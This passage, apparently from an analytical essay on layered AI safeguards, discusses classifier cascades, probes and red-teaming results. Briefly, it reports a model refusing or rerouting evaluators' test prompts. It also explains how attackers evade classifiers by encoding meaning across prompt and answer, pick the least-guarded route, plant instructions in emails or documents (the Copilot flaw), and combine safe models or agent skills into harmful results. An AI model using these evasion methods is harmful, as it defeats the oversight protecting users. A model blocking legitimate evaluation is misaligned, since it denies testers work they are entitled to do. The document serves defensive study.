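
The input classifier checks the prompt before an answer exists, and the output classifier checks the answer without the prompt. If the prompt gives ordinary words a private meaning, the answer may contain only ordinary words. The prompt and the answer can then each look harmless alone but convey something dangerous together.

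This differs from a case where two classifiers share a blind spot, because here neither classifier has the information it needs. Stricter minimums for each would have helped little if the tests used prompts and answers separately, because each classifier would have been right, by the standard of such a test, to let its half through.

These attacks do have a drawback for the attacker, because disguising an answer makes the model less capable. On a test of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2 percent, but it scored 49 percent under one of the attacks and 32.3 percent under another. Cunningham and colleagues are not reassured by this, because such a wide gap between two attacks suggests that people could find others that reduce the model's capability even less.

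Their remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and then continues through the answer, judging the two together. It needed no special training, because the existing input classifier also worked well when given both texts. Red-teamers tested this and later versions with eight questions, and an attack that succeeded on more than five of them counted as a serious failure (a "high-risk vulnerability").

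| Version | Attempts | Serious failures | Failures per million attempts | Cost of safeguards (first row = 100) | User queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

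### How much can 13 failures and 2 failures show?

The exchange classifier had less than half the failure rate of the separate classifiers, but the counts are small. The separate classifiers faced about three quarters of the attempts and had 13 of the 15 failures. If the two versions were equally strong, we would expect the separate classifiers to have about 11 failures, and they would have 13 or more about one time in four by chance.

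The later versions add some evidence, because they also read the whole exchange. The three versions that read it had 8 serious failures in 993,000 attempts combined. If reading the exchange made no difference, a split at least this favourable would occur about one time in 22. The true chance is probably higher, because the calculation treats each attempt as independent. A red-teamer who finds a weakness tries variations on it, so failures tend to cluster.

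The guarded model also changed, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 with the separate classifiers to Claude Opus 4 with the exchange classifier, though Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this mattered much. The exchange classifier was larger than the output classifier it replaced, so some of the improvement may come from size. For the last two versions, Anthropic replaced half of the questions, gave red-teamers sample questions with the marking schemes, and raised the rewards for attacks that worked on many questions.

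The exchange classifier also had fewer severe failures. Four of the 13 attacks on the separate classifiers succeeded on all eight questions, and the red-teamers estimated that these four took an average of 27 hours to find. Only one attack on the exchange classifier succeeded on all eight, and it took 100 hours. Still, the best reason to believe that reading both texts helps is that it gives the exchange classifier information the separate classifiers lacked. The counts are consistent with that explanation, but the size of the benefit remains very uncertain.

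### A weaker first stage

The exchange classifier increased the compute the safeguards needed by half, so Anthropic next built a cascade. A small classifier read every exchange and passed about 10 percent to a second classifier roughly three times its size. Running the small classifier on every exchange used about 77 percent of the total compute.

As in any cascade, the first stage needed a low miss rate but could raise many false alarms. Anthropic therefore set the first classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of the attacks in its internal collections. It could accept flags on 10 percent of all traffic, a rate that would ruin the product if every flag meant a refusal. The second classifier makes the final decision, so it needs to produce few misses and few false alarms on the exchanges it receives.

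The cascade failed at almost exactly the same rate as the single exchange classifier, with no sign that the weaker first stage let more attacks through. However, with only 5 failures in one test and 2 in the other, even a twofold difference could easily have gone unnoticed. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, with considerable effort and automated tools. The table's failure count excludes these jailbreaks.

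### A probe as the first stage

In the January 2026 version, a probe replaces the small classifier. The probe reads activations that the model already computes while writing its answer, so it adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with Google's open Gemma models. A probe on the 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or roughly 20,000 times as many.

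On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the probe stopped more attacks than the small classifier and nearly as many as the larger one. It also flagged more harmless scientific questions than either classifier, which would be a drawback if the probe made the final decision alone.

The probe sends about 5.5 percent of traffic to the larger classifier. The system then combines the two scores:

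final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

These are raw scores, which can be any number, and higher numbers mean greater suspicion. Suppose the system blocks anything above 0. If the probe gives 3 and the classifier gives −2, the final score is 1.65 − 0.90 = 0.75, and the system blocks the exchange. If the probe gives only 1, the final score is 0.55 − 0.90 = −0.35, and the exchange goes through. An average lets a strong signal from one component outweigh a weak signal from the other, whereas the "either" and "both" rules count a narrow verdict as much as a clear one.

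The system depends on the probe and the classifier in different ways. If the classifier gives a harmful exchange too low a score, a high score from the probe can still get it blocked. But the classifier never examines an exchange that the probe fails to send on, so the probe needs a strict limit on misses when it decides what to send, while the classifier's limit depends on how good the probe is. Avoiding false alarms depends on the second stage. The system refuses 0.05 percent of queries, so the second stage has to clear about 109 of every 110 exchanges it receives.

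The probe also depends on the model it guards. It reads that model's activations, so Anthropic has to train and test a new probe for each new model. Anthropic can reuse a classifier that reads only text.

### Results for the version with the probe

Red-teamers spent about 1,700 hours on this version and found one serious failure in 198,000 attempts and no universal jailbreak. That failure rate is the lowest of the four, but a single failure is consistent with a true rate from about 1 in 8 million attempts to 1 in 36,000. The rate for the original pair of classifiers, about 1 in 53,000, falls within that range.

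The savings in compute are much clearer than the gain in safety. The safeguards now use 3.5 percent of the compute that the separate classifiers used. Anthropic measured a refusal rate of 0.05 percent over a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, in a trial where the system scored queries but did not act on the scores. Anthropic describes this as an 87 percent drop from the 2025 system's 0.38 percent. But when Cunningham and colleagues built their own version of the 2025 system, it refused 0.073 percent, which makes the drop about a third. The cascade without a probe refused less than 0.05 percent.

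Cunningham and colleagues also compared how different safeguards ranked attacks from least to most suspicious. The probe's ranking correlated less with the larger classifier's than the smaller classifier's did, even though all three learned from similar data. This fits Yang's finding that safeguards of different kinds overlap less. But the correlation covers every score, not just the misses, so we can't use it to calculate a joint miss rate.

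In a more direct comparison, the probe and the larger classifier together stopped more of the recorded attacks than the two classifiers together, and used less compute. The researchers tuned each pair's weights on the same attacks they used to test it, so every pair looks somewhat better than it is. This tuning probably did not create the result, because equal weights worked nearly as well for the probe and larger classifier.

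### Google's probes for Gemini

Google also uses probes to protect its Gemini models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes the research behind them, which concerns requests for help with cyberattacks. These probes read only the user's input, so they cannot detect harm that is apparent only in the answer.

Google's cascade has two thresholds. The system lets a request through if the probe's score is below the lower threshold and flags it if the score is above the upper one. A language model decides only the cases in between. In Anthropic's cascade, the second stage can overturn any false alarm by the probe, but nothing in Google's corrects a wrong score that falls outside the two thresholds. Google's probe therefore needs to be reliable at both extremes, though it can leave as many cases to the language model as Google is willing to pay for.

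The probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash together had a lower error score than either alone when Flash decided about 8 percent of cases. A cascade of the two could also beat Flash alone at roughly one fiftieth of the cost. The uncertainty is large enough that these rankings could be due to chance.

Kramár and colleagues also tested each classifier separately on several kinds of request. These are some of the results for the probe they selected, for Flash, and for a simple probe that averages its scores over the whole prompt:

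| Test | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Simple probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short attack requests missed | 8.6% | 8.6% | 13.7% |
| Attack requests in very long prompts missed | 3.0% | 6.1% | 99.1% |
| Attacks over several turns missed | 26.3% | 13.5% | 63.3% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 2.4% | 8.7% | 70.5% |
| Attacks disguised as stories missed | 42.5% | 20.7% | 47.6% |
| Ordinary coding requests flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% | 1.1% |

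A minimum level offers little assurance if the test leaves out conditions that users can easily create. If Google had required a probe to miss no more than 15 percent of short attack requests, the simple probe would have passed. But it missed almost every attack in long prompts, where hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens dilute the average.

A single overall score can also be misleading. Kramár and colleagues use one that counts flagging an ordinary request ten times as heavily as missing an attack. The selected probe's overall error by this measure is 2.6 percent, although it missed more than two fifths of the attacks disguised as stories. They say their methods do not greatly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

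### What one weak spot cost Fable 5

Anthropic's later models show that a model's availability can depend on a single classifier, and for reasons besides danger. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon found a way past the cybersecurity safeguards of Claude Fable 5 within days of its release on 9 June 2026. The US government responded on 12 June with export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic had no quick way to check nationality, so it withdrew the model for everyone until 1 July.

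Anthropic says that the bypass gave access only to routine defensive work, and that several weaker models could find the same software flaws. If that is right, the gap barely reduced the system's safety but still made the product worthless for almost three weeks, which is close to what Caves meant. Anthropic retrained the classifier to block the technique in over 99 percent of cases, but this also caused more false alarms in everyday programming.

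Fable 5 sends blocked requests to a less capable Claude model instead of refusing them, so false alarms do less harm and Anthropic can tolerate more of them. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company first blocked almost all biology questions and later retrained the classifier, which cut the number of rerouted biology requests by about 85 percent. But the weaker model is an added component, and the arrangement is safe only if that model cannot give dangerous help itself.

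The rerouting also hampered outside testing. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that several organizations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or passed them to the weaker model. On one programming benchmark, it refused or rerouted every prompt.

Anthropic has since added another layer. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude rates the safety of each conversation straight after replying. At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, the ratings flagged 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones. Those figures measure agreement with the other classifier, so they don't cover misuse that both miss. Zhang and colleagues also report that the new layer has uncovered large-scale misuse that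 other methods had missed.

### Tests by governments and by machines

Government testers have had more success against such safeguards than the paid red-teamers. Anthropic has acknowledged that its work with the US and UK government AI testing institutes found universal jailbreaks, which it used to improve its filters. The UK's AI Security Institute has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested, although it reports a 40-fold difference in the expert effort required between two models released six months apart. In February 2026, it announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

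Anthropic's automated attacks also cast doubt on counts from human red-teaming. In October 2026, Anthropic compared an automated system with the best human submissions to its bug bounties, using eight questions and three generations of its biology classifiers. The automated system won in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, whereas the bounties had run for weeks or months. These classifiers were newer than those in the January paper, but the result suggests that a low count of human successes may be due more to the limits of the human search than to the strength of the safeguards.

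Protection also varies by type of harm. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the head of UK AISI's red team, describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for a narrow category of biological misuse but about ten minutes for other kinds of harm.

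## What changes when an attacker can choose where to strike?

A film crew wants its film to succeed. A careless sound recordist ruins scenes more or less at random, so an average over many scenes is a fair guide to the damage. But a safeguard in an AI system may face an attacker who sends it only the cases it is likely to miss, and then its average performance is a poor guide to the damage.

A miss rate is an average over the cases in a test. Google's probe for Gemini missed 8.6 percent of short attack requests but 42.5 percent of attacks disguised as stories. In a test with nine short requests for every story, it would miss about 12 percent overall. An attacker who discovers the gap will send only stories, and 42.5 percent of them will get through, more than three times the average in that test.

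In *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, Littlewood and Strigini (2004) drew the same lesson for intrusion detectors, programs that watch a network for signs of a break-in. They want testers to report results separately for each type of attack, because attackers decide how often each type occurs. They still think probabilities apply to deliberate attacks, because attackers have only partial knowledge of the system and its owner cannot predict when the next successful attack will come.

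Attackers can also invent cases that no test contained. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examines attacks in which someone plants instructions in data that an AI agent will read. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11 percent of the time against the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Testers then designed new attacks for that model, and the strongest succeeded 81 percent of the time on tasks they had not used to develop it. That model is now old, but CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a later contest in which every one of 13 leading models failed at least once. Over 400 people took part and made more than 250,000 attempts.

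### Repeated tries

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each try independently succeeds with probability *J*, the chance of at least one success in *N* tries is

1 − (1 − *J*)ᴺ

If three independent safeguards each miss 10 percent of attacks, 0.1 percent of attacks get past all three. An attacker who tries 1,000 times has a 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent, chance of succeeding at least once.

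Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, uses this formula to ask whether defenders can keep up if AI lets attackers make vastly more attempts. He also considers attackers who learn, so that once they have beaten a safeguard they can beat it every time. If a safeguard misses a share *p* of attacks, a learner fails (1 − *p*)/*p* times on average before beating it, which is nine times when *p* is 0.1. Here is what his two formulas give for safeguards that each miss 10 percent:

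| Safeguards | Joint miss rate | Chance of a success in 1,000 independent tries | Average failures before a learner succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1% | 63% | 27 |
| 4 | 0.01% | 9.5% | 36 |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1.0% | 45 |

If attackers don't learn, a few more safeguards offset a large increase in attempts. Eight safeguards would keep the risk at about 1 percent even after a million tries. But if each safeguard also blocks 2 percent of harmless requests, independently of the others, all eight together would block about 15 percent of harmless requests.

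Against an attacker who learns from failed tries, each extra safeguard adds only nine failures. How much those failures help the defender depends on whether anyone notices them. If the defender has a 5 percent chance of detecting each failed try, an attacker who fails 27 times has about a 25 percent chance of staying hidden, and one who fails 45 times has about a 10 percent chance. Lohn calculates that 15 safeguards, each needing about 20 attempts to break, would probably hold against 100,000 such attackers. Lohn assumes that defenders repair everything an attacker has broken once they detect the attack, and that attackers do not share what they learn. The second assumption is doubtful for jailbreaks, because anyone can publish them.

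Repeated attacks are seldom independent. When CAISI repeated attacks on five tasks 25 times each, the average success rate rose from 57 to 80 percent. If every try at every task had an independent 57 percent chance, the attacks would almost certainly have succeeded at least once on all five. Repeating the same attack evidently helps little on some tasks, so the formula can overstate how much an attacker gains from repetition alone.

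On the other hand, an attacker may be able to make their failed attempts on a different system from the one they want to break. In the later competition, CAISI found that attacks developed against the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the less robust ones, while the reverse was not true. Someone could perfect an attack on one company's model and then use it on the model of another company, which would not have seen the failed attempts.

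### The rule by routes

So far the attacker has had only one way in, but most systems have several routes. A route is a path by which harm can pass through the system, together with the safeguards on that path.

Suppose the laboratory supply company's assistant also reads documents that suppliers send in. A harmful instruction can arrive through the chat window, which has three safeguards, or inside a document, which only a fourth safeguard checks. Each safeguard misses 10 percent of the harmful instructions it checks. If the three chat safeguards fail independently, which is optimistic for similar safeguards, together they miss 0.1 percent, compared with 10 percent for the document safeguard.

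An attacker who knows this will send a document. The system's exposure, the chance that one well-chosen try succeeds, is therefore the largest of the routes' joint miss rates:

exposure = max(*J*₁, *J*₂, …, *Jₘ*)

| Change | Chat route | Document route | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 10% | 10% |
| Add a safeguard to the chat route | 0.01% | 10% | 10% |
| Make one chat safeguard useless | 1% | 10% | 10% |
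| Add a safeguard to the document route | 0.1% | 1% | 1% |
| Add a safeguard that covers both routes | 0.01% | 1% | 1% |

Each safeguard misses 10 percent of attacks, independently of the others. The chat route has three safeguards and the document route has one, so an attacker who can choose does best by document, with a 10 percent chance of success per try. Improving the chat route doesn't change that chance, and neither does removing one of its safeguards. Ten independent tries by document have a 65 percent chance of at least one success, slightly more than 1,000 tries by chat.

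An average miss rate would hide the problem. If 99 percent of the harmful cases in a test came by chat and 1 percent by document, the system would miss about 0.2 percent of them. Once attackers switched to documents, it would miss about 10 percent. When failures are accidental, the company can weight each route by how often harmful cases arrive on it, but an attacker can change those frequencies by choosing which route to use.

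The limit claim is therefore true of routes, because the system is no safer than its most exposed route. If the company wants an exposure of at most 1 percent, every route has to meet that figure. A single safeguard has to meet it only if it is the only one on its route or the others there do nothing.

### Complete mediation and the weakest link

The worst case is a route that nobody remembered to guard. Everything gets through it, so the exposure is 100 percent however good the other routes are. To prevent this, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) set out the principle of complete mediation, which requires a system to check every access to every object for authority, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. The paper also warned against remembering the result of an earlier check, since someone's permissions may have changed.

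Complete mediation requires a check on every route but does not specify how good an imperfect check must be. This mattered less for the permissions the principle was designed for, because a correctly written program can check them exactly. A classifier that reads every document but misses a tenth of the harmful ones satisfies the principle and still leaves an exposure of 10 percent.

The security writer Bruce Schneier popularized a blunter version in the *Preface* to *Secrets and Lies*: "Security is a chain; it's only as secure as the weakest link." As a consultant he had found that the weak points were bad programming, poor passwords and people, and rarely the mathematics of encryption. The computer scientist Jaap-Henk Hoepman, in *The Weakest Link Fallacy*, replies that well-designed systems are not chains. A burglar who breaks the weakest lock in a house still has to get past the alarm,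 so the house is as secure as that lock and the alarm combined.

Both are right about different parts of the same system. The doors are alternative routes, so the burglar picks the weakest, but the alarm covers every door, just as one safeguard covers both routes in the last row of the table. A company that doesn't know which of its routes is weakest has a good reason to put its next safeguard at a point that every route passes through.

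Schneier's *Attack Trees* (1999) had already combined the two ideas in a method for calculating what an attack costs. The method adds up the costs of steps that an attacker must complete together, and takes the lowest cost where there are alternatives. In his example of a safe, the cheapest attack without special equipment is to bribe someone who knows the combination, for $20,000. Paying that person better might raise the price of a bribe to $80,000, but the cost of opening the safe would rise only to $60,000, which is the cost of threatening the person instead. Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* (2026) describes the same structure as "OR-of-ANDs", meaning that an attacker needs only one path but has to get past everything on it.

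Extra safeguards on one route may also add less protection than expected from their number. Littlewood and Strigini consider an attacker who wants to corrupt data on several servers that back one another up. If each server has its own well-chosen password, the attacker's work grows with the number of servers. If all of them run software with the same hidden defect, the extra servers add almost no protection. If corrupting one server corrupts the whole group, the servers are in series, and each new one gives the attacker another target.

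### Attackers with limited budgets

The rule by routes assumes an attacker who knows every route and can use any of them at the same cost. Few attackers are in that position. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, points out that if defenders had to block every attack, almost any single security measure would be worthless, since some gap would always remain. Yet most internet users ignore most precautions and escape regular harm. Attackers are far too few to give each user individual attention, and criminals need their gains to exceed their costs.

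Finding suitable victims is one of those costs. If 1 target in 10,000 is worth attacking and a criminal needs 1 in 20 attacks to pay off, the criminal must find a visible trait that is 500 times as common among worthwhile targets as among the rest. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of a pet's name, which might occasionally get an attacker into a bank account. Learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

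Costs can even change which route is weakest. Suppose a try by chat costs an attacker 10 cents, while a try by document costs $50, because it takes a convincing supplier's account. The average cost of one success is the cost of a try divided by the joint miss rate:

- chat: $0.10 ÷ 0.001 = $100
- document: $50 ÷ 0.1 = $500

If a success is worth $400 to a thief, only the chat route is profitable, although its joint miss rate is a hundred times lower. Adding a fourth safeguard to that route would raise the cost to $1,000 and make both routes unprofitable. So the claim that improving the chat route changes nothing holds only when attempts cost about the same on both routes, or when the attacker doesn't care about the cost.

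Herley's argument covers only crime for money, and a government or terrorist group may spend far more than a thief would. The effort an attack requires also falls, as the speed of Anthropic's automated attacks suggests. If automation made attempts through documents take as little effort as attempts through chat, the document route would again be the weakest by a wide margin.

Attackers also switch to other routes when defenders secure one. *The Iterated Weakest Link* (Böhme and Moore, 2010) describes this happening after British banks replaced signatures with chips and PINs. Fraud in shops fell, but criminals took cloned cards to foreign cash machines that lacked the new protection. Fraud in sales without a card present also rose, by much more than the banks had forecast.

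In Böhme and Moore's model, an attacker knows which route is cheapest and the defender can only guess. Leaving some routes unguarded and repairing them after an attack can then be more profitable than defending them all from the start. With moderate uncertainty, a defender who can respond later starts with 9 defences, while one who cannot starts with 12. Attacks succeed in 6.1 percent of rounds instead of 2.4 percent, but the return on security spending rises from about 31 to 53 percent. These figures assume that each attack costs the defender $25,000 on an asset worth $1 million. Waiting to repair routes until after an attack would be reckless where one success could help someone make a biological weapon, and Böhme and Moore note that their model leaves out losses to everyone else.

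### The Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw of 2025

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can draw on an organization's emails and files. In 2025, the security company Aim Security found a way for an outsider to extract that information. The public catalogue of software vulnerabilities lists the flaw as CVE-2025-32711. According to GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), Microsoft reserved the number on 9 April and published the entry on 11 June.

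The attack began with an email from outside and went through Copilot, which had access to the organization's content, to a connection the attacker could observe. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the attack required no privileges and no action by the victim. It would therefore have bypassed a filter on what employees typed into Copilot, however well the filter worked.

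The researchers' attack got past every safeguard on its route, but the one-sentence official description, reproduced in INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), does not list them. A month later, Microsoft (2025) described the kinds of safeguards it uses in such products. Standing instructions, and markings that set outside text apart, are meant to keep the model from obeying that text. A classifier checks for planted instructions. Access controls limit what the assistant can read, other software blocks known ways for data to leave, and some actions need the user's consent.

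Microsoft repaired the flaw on its own servers and said it knew of no attacks on customers. It did not specify in the official description which component it changed. When someone reports a leak, Microsoft generally blocks the whole class of leak. That makes sense under the rule by routes, because a block at the exit protects against instructions planted in emails, web pages and shared files. Microsoft also prefers such blocks because they can guarantee that a particular attack fails, whereas a classifier only makes the attack less likely to succeed.

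The case fits the rule's structure but cannot be used to test the rule's arithmetic, because nobody has published miss rates for Copilot's routes. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, but these scores do not measure how often an attack would succeed.

In May 2026, Microsoft published a second entry under the same title, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026). The title could cover many kinds of leak, so the second flaw may have had little in common with the first. Either the 2025 repair left another route open, or later changes to the product created one.

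## Can safe components make an unsafe system?

According to the sufficiency claim, a system is safe if every component reaches the minimum level of safety. Under Kremer's formula, the claim can fail because small shortfalls accumulate across many components. A higher minimum would solve that problem, but it would not prevent accidents in which every component works exactly as its designers specified.

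### A reactor in which nothing failed

The engineer Nancy Leveson argues that engineers often confuse reliability with safety. Her book *Engineering a Safer World* (2016) defines reliability as the probability that something meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions, and safety as the absence of accidents, meaning unplanned and unacceptable losses. A component fails only if it doesn't meet its requirements, so a perfectly reliable component can still cause an accident if its requirements are wrong for the situation.

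*A system-theoretic, control-inspired view and approach to process safety* (Leveson and Stephanopoulos, 2014) describes an accident at a chemical reactor in England. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and of cooling water to a condenser, which removed heat. If the computer detected a fault anywhere in the plant, its specification required it to sound an alarm and leave the controls as they were.

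One day the computer received a signal that the oil in a gearbox was low, so it sounded the alarm and froze the controls. But catalyst had just gone into the reactor, and the computer had only begun to increase the flow of cooling water. The flow stayed low, the reactor overheated, and its contents escaped through the relief valve into the atmosphere. Every component, including the software, had worked as specified.

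In any series, parallel or *k*-out-of-*n* arrangement, the system works when all its components work, so φ(1, …, 1) = 1. If a component "works" when it meets its specification, then φ(1, …, 1) = 0 for the reactor, because every component worked and the system still failed. Engineers who listed every combination of component failures would have missed this accident, and more reliable components would not have prevented it.

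Freezing the controls after a fault is reasonable while a plant runs steadily. It was dangerous here because of what the reactor was doing at that moment, which nobody could learn by studying the software alone. A defender of the sufficiency claim might still reply that the software was below the minimum because this rule was dangerous. But calling the software substandard because the reactor overheated would only make the sufficiency claim true by definition.

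Leveson also holds that safe systems can contain unreliable components, for instance if those components fail into a safe state. High reliability is therefore "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety".

### From reactors to AI

*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies Leveson's lessons to AI. One example is a model that predicts where crime will occur. Its developers may adjust its outputs to meet a statistical standard of fairness. But if the police who use it already patrol some neighbourhoods too heavily, they will still make more arrests there, and the developers may later retrain the model on those arrests. Dobbe concludes that designers should look for hazards in the whole system, including the sources of its data and the people who act on its output.

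This example is weaker evidence against the sufficiency claim than the reactor example, because biased policing is a defect in one part of the system. It shows that a minimum level of safety for the software is not enough, but it doesn't show that safe components can combine into an unsafe system.

Dobbe's account of a fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2016 comes closer. US investigators found that the car's automated system was not designed to recognize a truck crossing its path, and that its design let drivers stop paying attention for long periods. Tesla relied on the driver as a safeguard, but the automation made that safeguard less effective.

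*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) criticizes current work on AI safety for concentrating on components. The AUC, or area under the curve, measures how well a classifier separates two groups, such as harmful and harmless requests. The paper argues that AUC scores and benchmark results for bias or alignment describe a model but do not establish that a product containing it is safe. It also criticizes relying on guard models, filters and prompts for safety, as another example of the same mistake. It considers checking components necessary but not sufficient.

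Their criticism is fair when a developer tests a filter only by itself. It applies less well to Anthropic's classifiers, because Anthropic also paid people to attack the assembled system.

### Two harmless abilities and a forbidden result

A few accidents cannot show whether the problem is avoidable. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) offers a proof that safe components can make an unsafe system whenever a harmful result requires two abilities together.

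Suppose the laboratory supply company has one AI agent that can read customers' records but cannot contact anyone outside the company, and another that can send messages to any address but cannot see the records. Neither agent alone can leak a customer's records, but if the company merges them into one assistant, that assistant can.

Let *A* be the ability to read records, *B* the ability to send messages, and *F* the forbidden leak. The only rule is that *A* and *B* together make *F* possible. Spera's closure, written cl, is the set of everything a system can reach from the abilities it starts with:

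cl({*A*}) = {*A*}

cl({*B*}) = {*B*}

cl({*A*, *B*}) = {*A*, *B*, *F*}

The first two sets do not contain *F*, so each agent is safe, but the third does, so the merged assistant is unsafe. This could not happen if every rule required only one ability, because anything the merged assistant could reach would already be within reach of one of the agents.

To compute the closure, a program starts with the system's abilities, finds rules whose requirements are all present, and adds their results. It repeats this until nothing new appears. A faster version tracks how many requirements each rule is missing and applies the rule when that number reaches zero. With *n* abilities and *m* rules that each have at most *k* requirements, the work grows in proportion to *n* + *mk*.

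The repetition matters because an ability can take several rounds to appear. In Spera's example of booking a trip to Paris, an agent can at first only interpret the request and look up the traveller's profile. Interpreting the request lets it search for flights and hotels, and the searches and the profile then let it compare prices. After five rounds, the agent has gained ten more abilities, which a reviewer who looked only at the first two could easily miss.

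Spera calls a set of abilities minimal unsafe if it is unsafe but removing any one ability makes it safe. These sets resemble the minimal cut sets of reliability theory, except that they contain abilities that cause harm when all are present, rather than components that cause harm when all fail. A system is unsafe exactly when its abilities include a minimal unsafe set.

One of Spera's secondary results appears to be wrong. Spera states that checking whether a given set is minimal unsafe is coNP-complete, which would mean that no fast method is known. But the check can be done quickly by computing the closure of the set, then computing it again with each ability left out in turn. Finding every minimal unsafe set can still be slow, because there may be very many of them. The main theorem does not depend on the coNP-completeness claim.

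Spera grants that the mathematics behind the theorem is not new and presents its application to AI agents as the contribution. Logicians knew the same pattern from systems of if-then rules, and security researchers have studied dangerous combinations of permissions for decades. Spera works for Minerva CQ, which has a commercial interest in the method, and the paper lists a provisional patent on it.

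Spera examined 900 records of tasks that need several tools, taken from two public collections, to find out how common joint requirements are. In 383 of them, or 42.6 percent, at least one step needed two or more earlier results together. This is the structure behind the theorem, but the figure doesn't measure how often it leads to harm. Most such steps are presumably harmless, such as booking a flight once the price and the visa are settled. In the larger collection, a program identified the joint requirements, and people checked only a tenth of the records.

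Spera also claims, too strongly, that better component design cannot fix the problem. If the company banned every component that can send data outside, no combination of the remaining ones could leak records in this way. The company would lose many useful products, but the sufficiency claim would hold for that harm. The theorem shows that a minimum is not sufficient if it judges each component only by the harm it can do alone.

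### How often do harmless parts combine into harm?

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt had already shown by experiment in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024) that testing models one at a time is not enough. They paired a capable model that refuses harmful requests with a weaker model that often complies but does the job poorly. By giving each model the part of a task that suited it, they succeeded far more often than with either model alone. In one test, the best-matched pair succeeded 43 percent of the time, while neither model alone succeeded more than about 3 percent of the time.

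The capable model was safe because it would refuse the harmful task, and the other because it lacked the ability to do it. The capable model never had to produce anything harmful, so even perfect refusal training would not have stopped the two models from doing the task together.

Later work has concentrated on skills, which are packages of instructions and programs that users add to an AI agent. Public registries offer thousands of them and usually check each one separately. In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) wrote ten rules against dangerous combinations of abilities, such as reading files and sending data out, and applied them to 1,520 skills from one registry. They found that 651 of the skills broke no rule on their own, but 22 percent of the 211,575 possible pairs of those skills broke at least one.

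Most of those warnings were false alarms. The program that identified abilities sometimes counted an ability that a skill's description only mentioned. A person reviewed a sample of 200 warnings and confirmed about 18 percent, after weighting for how common each type was. Wang and colleagues estimate that roughly 4 percent of all the pairs are risky. That estimate depends on one reviewer, who saw the verdicts of two AI models before deciding.

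A risky pair causes harm only if the agent uses the two abilities together. In *Runaway Reaction*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents do this. They collected 4,000 public skills and chose eight kinds of harm, including stealing passwords and destroying files. For each kind, they selected 70 pairs of skills that together had the necessary abilities, 560 in all. They ran the pairs in an isolated environment and counted a run as harmful only if the damage occurred there, regardless of what the agent wrote.

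| Pairs of unmodified skills | Prompt | Harmful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Selected for their abilities, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Helps connect the skills | 27.9% |
| Selected for their abilities, with GPT-4o mini | Helps connect the skills | 9.7% |
| Selected for their abilities | Strictly benign | 17.0% |
| Selected for a description related to the harm | Strictly benign | 7.1% |
| Random | Strictly benign | 3.1% |

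About 98 percent of the selected skills had passed each of three commercial or public scanners that check skills one at a time. Passing was therefore little evidence of how the skills would behave in pairs.

Zhou and colleagues looked for pairs that could do damage, so the 17 percent figure doesn't measure the risk to an ordinary user. The figure for random pairs is a better guide, though few people install skills at random. Someone who wants to cause harm could succeed much more than 17 percent of the time. When the researchers rewrote both skills in a pair to work together and used the more helpful prompt, harm occurred in 73.8 percent of runs with DeepSeek's model and 32.1 percent with GPT-4o mini. Between 92 and 97 percent of the rewritten skills still passed each scanner.

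Spera's theorem covers harm that requires a new combination of abilities, but skills can also combine badly by influencing the agent's judgement. *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (Xie, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested both. When one skill found a target and another could act on it, harm occurred in up to 33.6 percent of runs, compared with almost none for single skills. In a separate test, a skill supplied advice or audit findings, which the agent tended to treat as permission, and risky approvals rose from 15.7 to 27.0 percent. The agent could already approve the request, so a list of forbidden combinations of abilities would not have caught this.

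### Does a safe whole imply safe parts?

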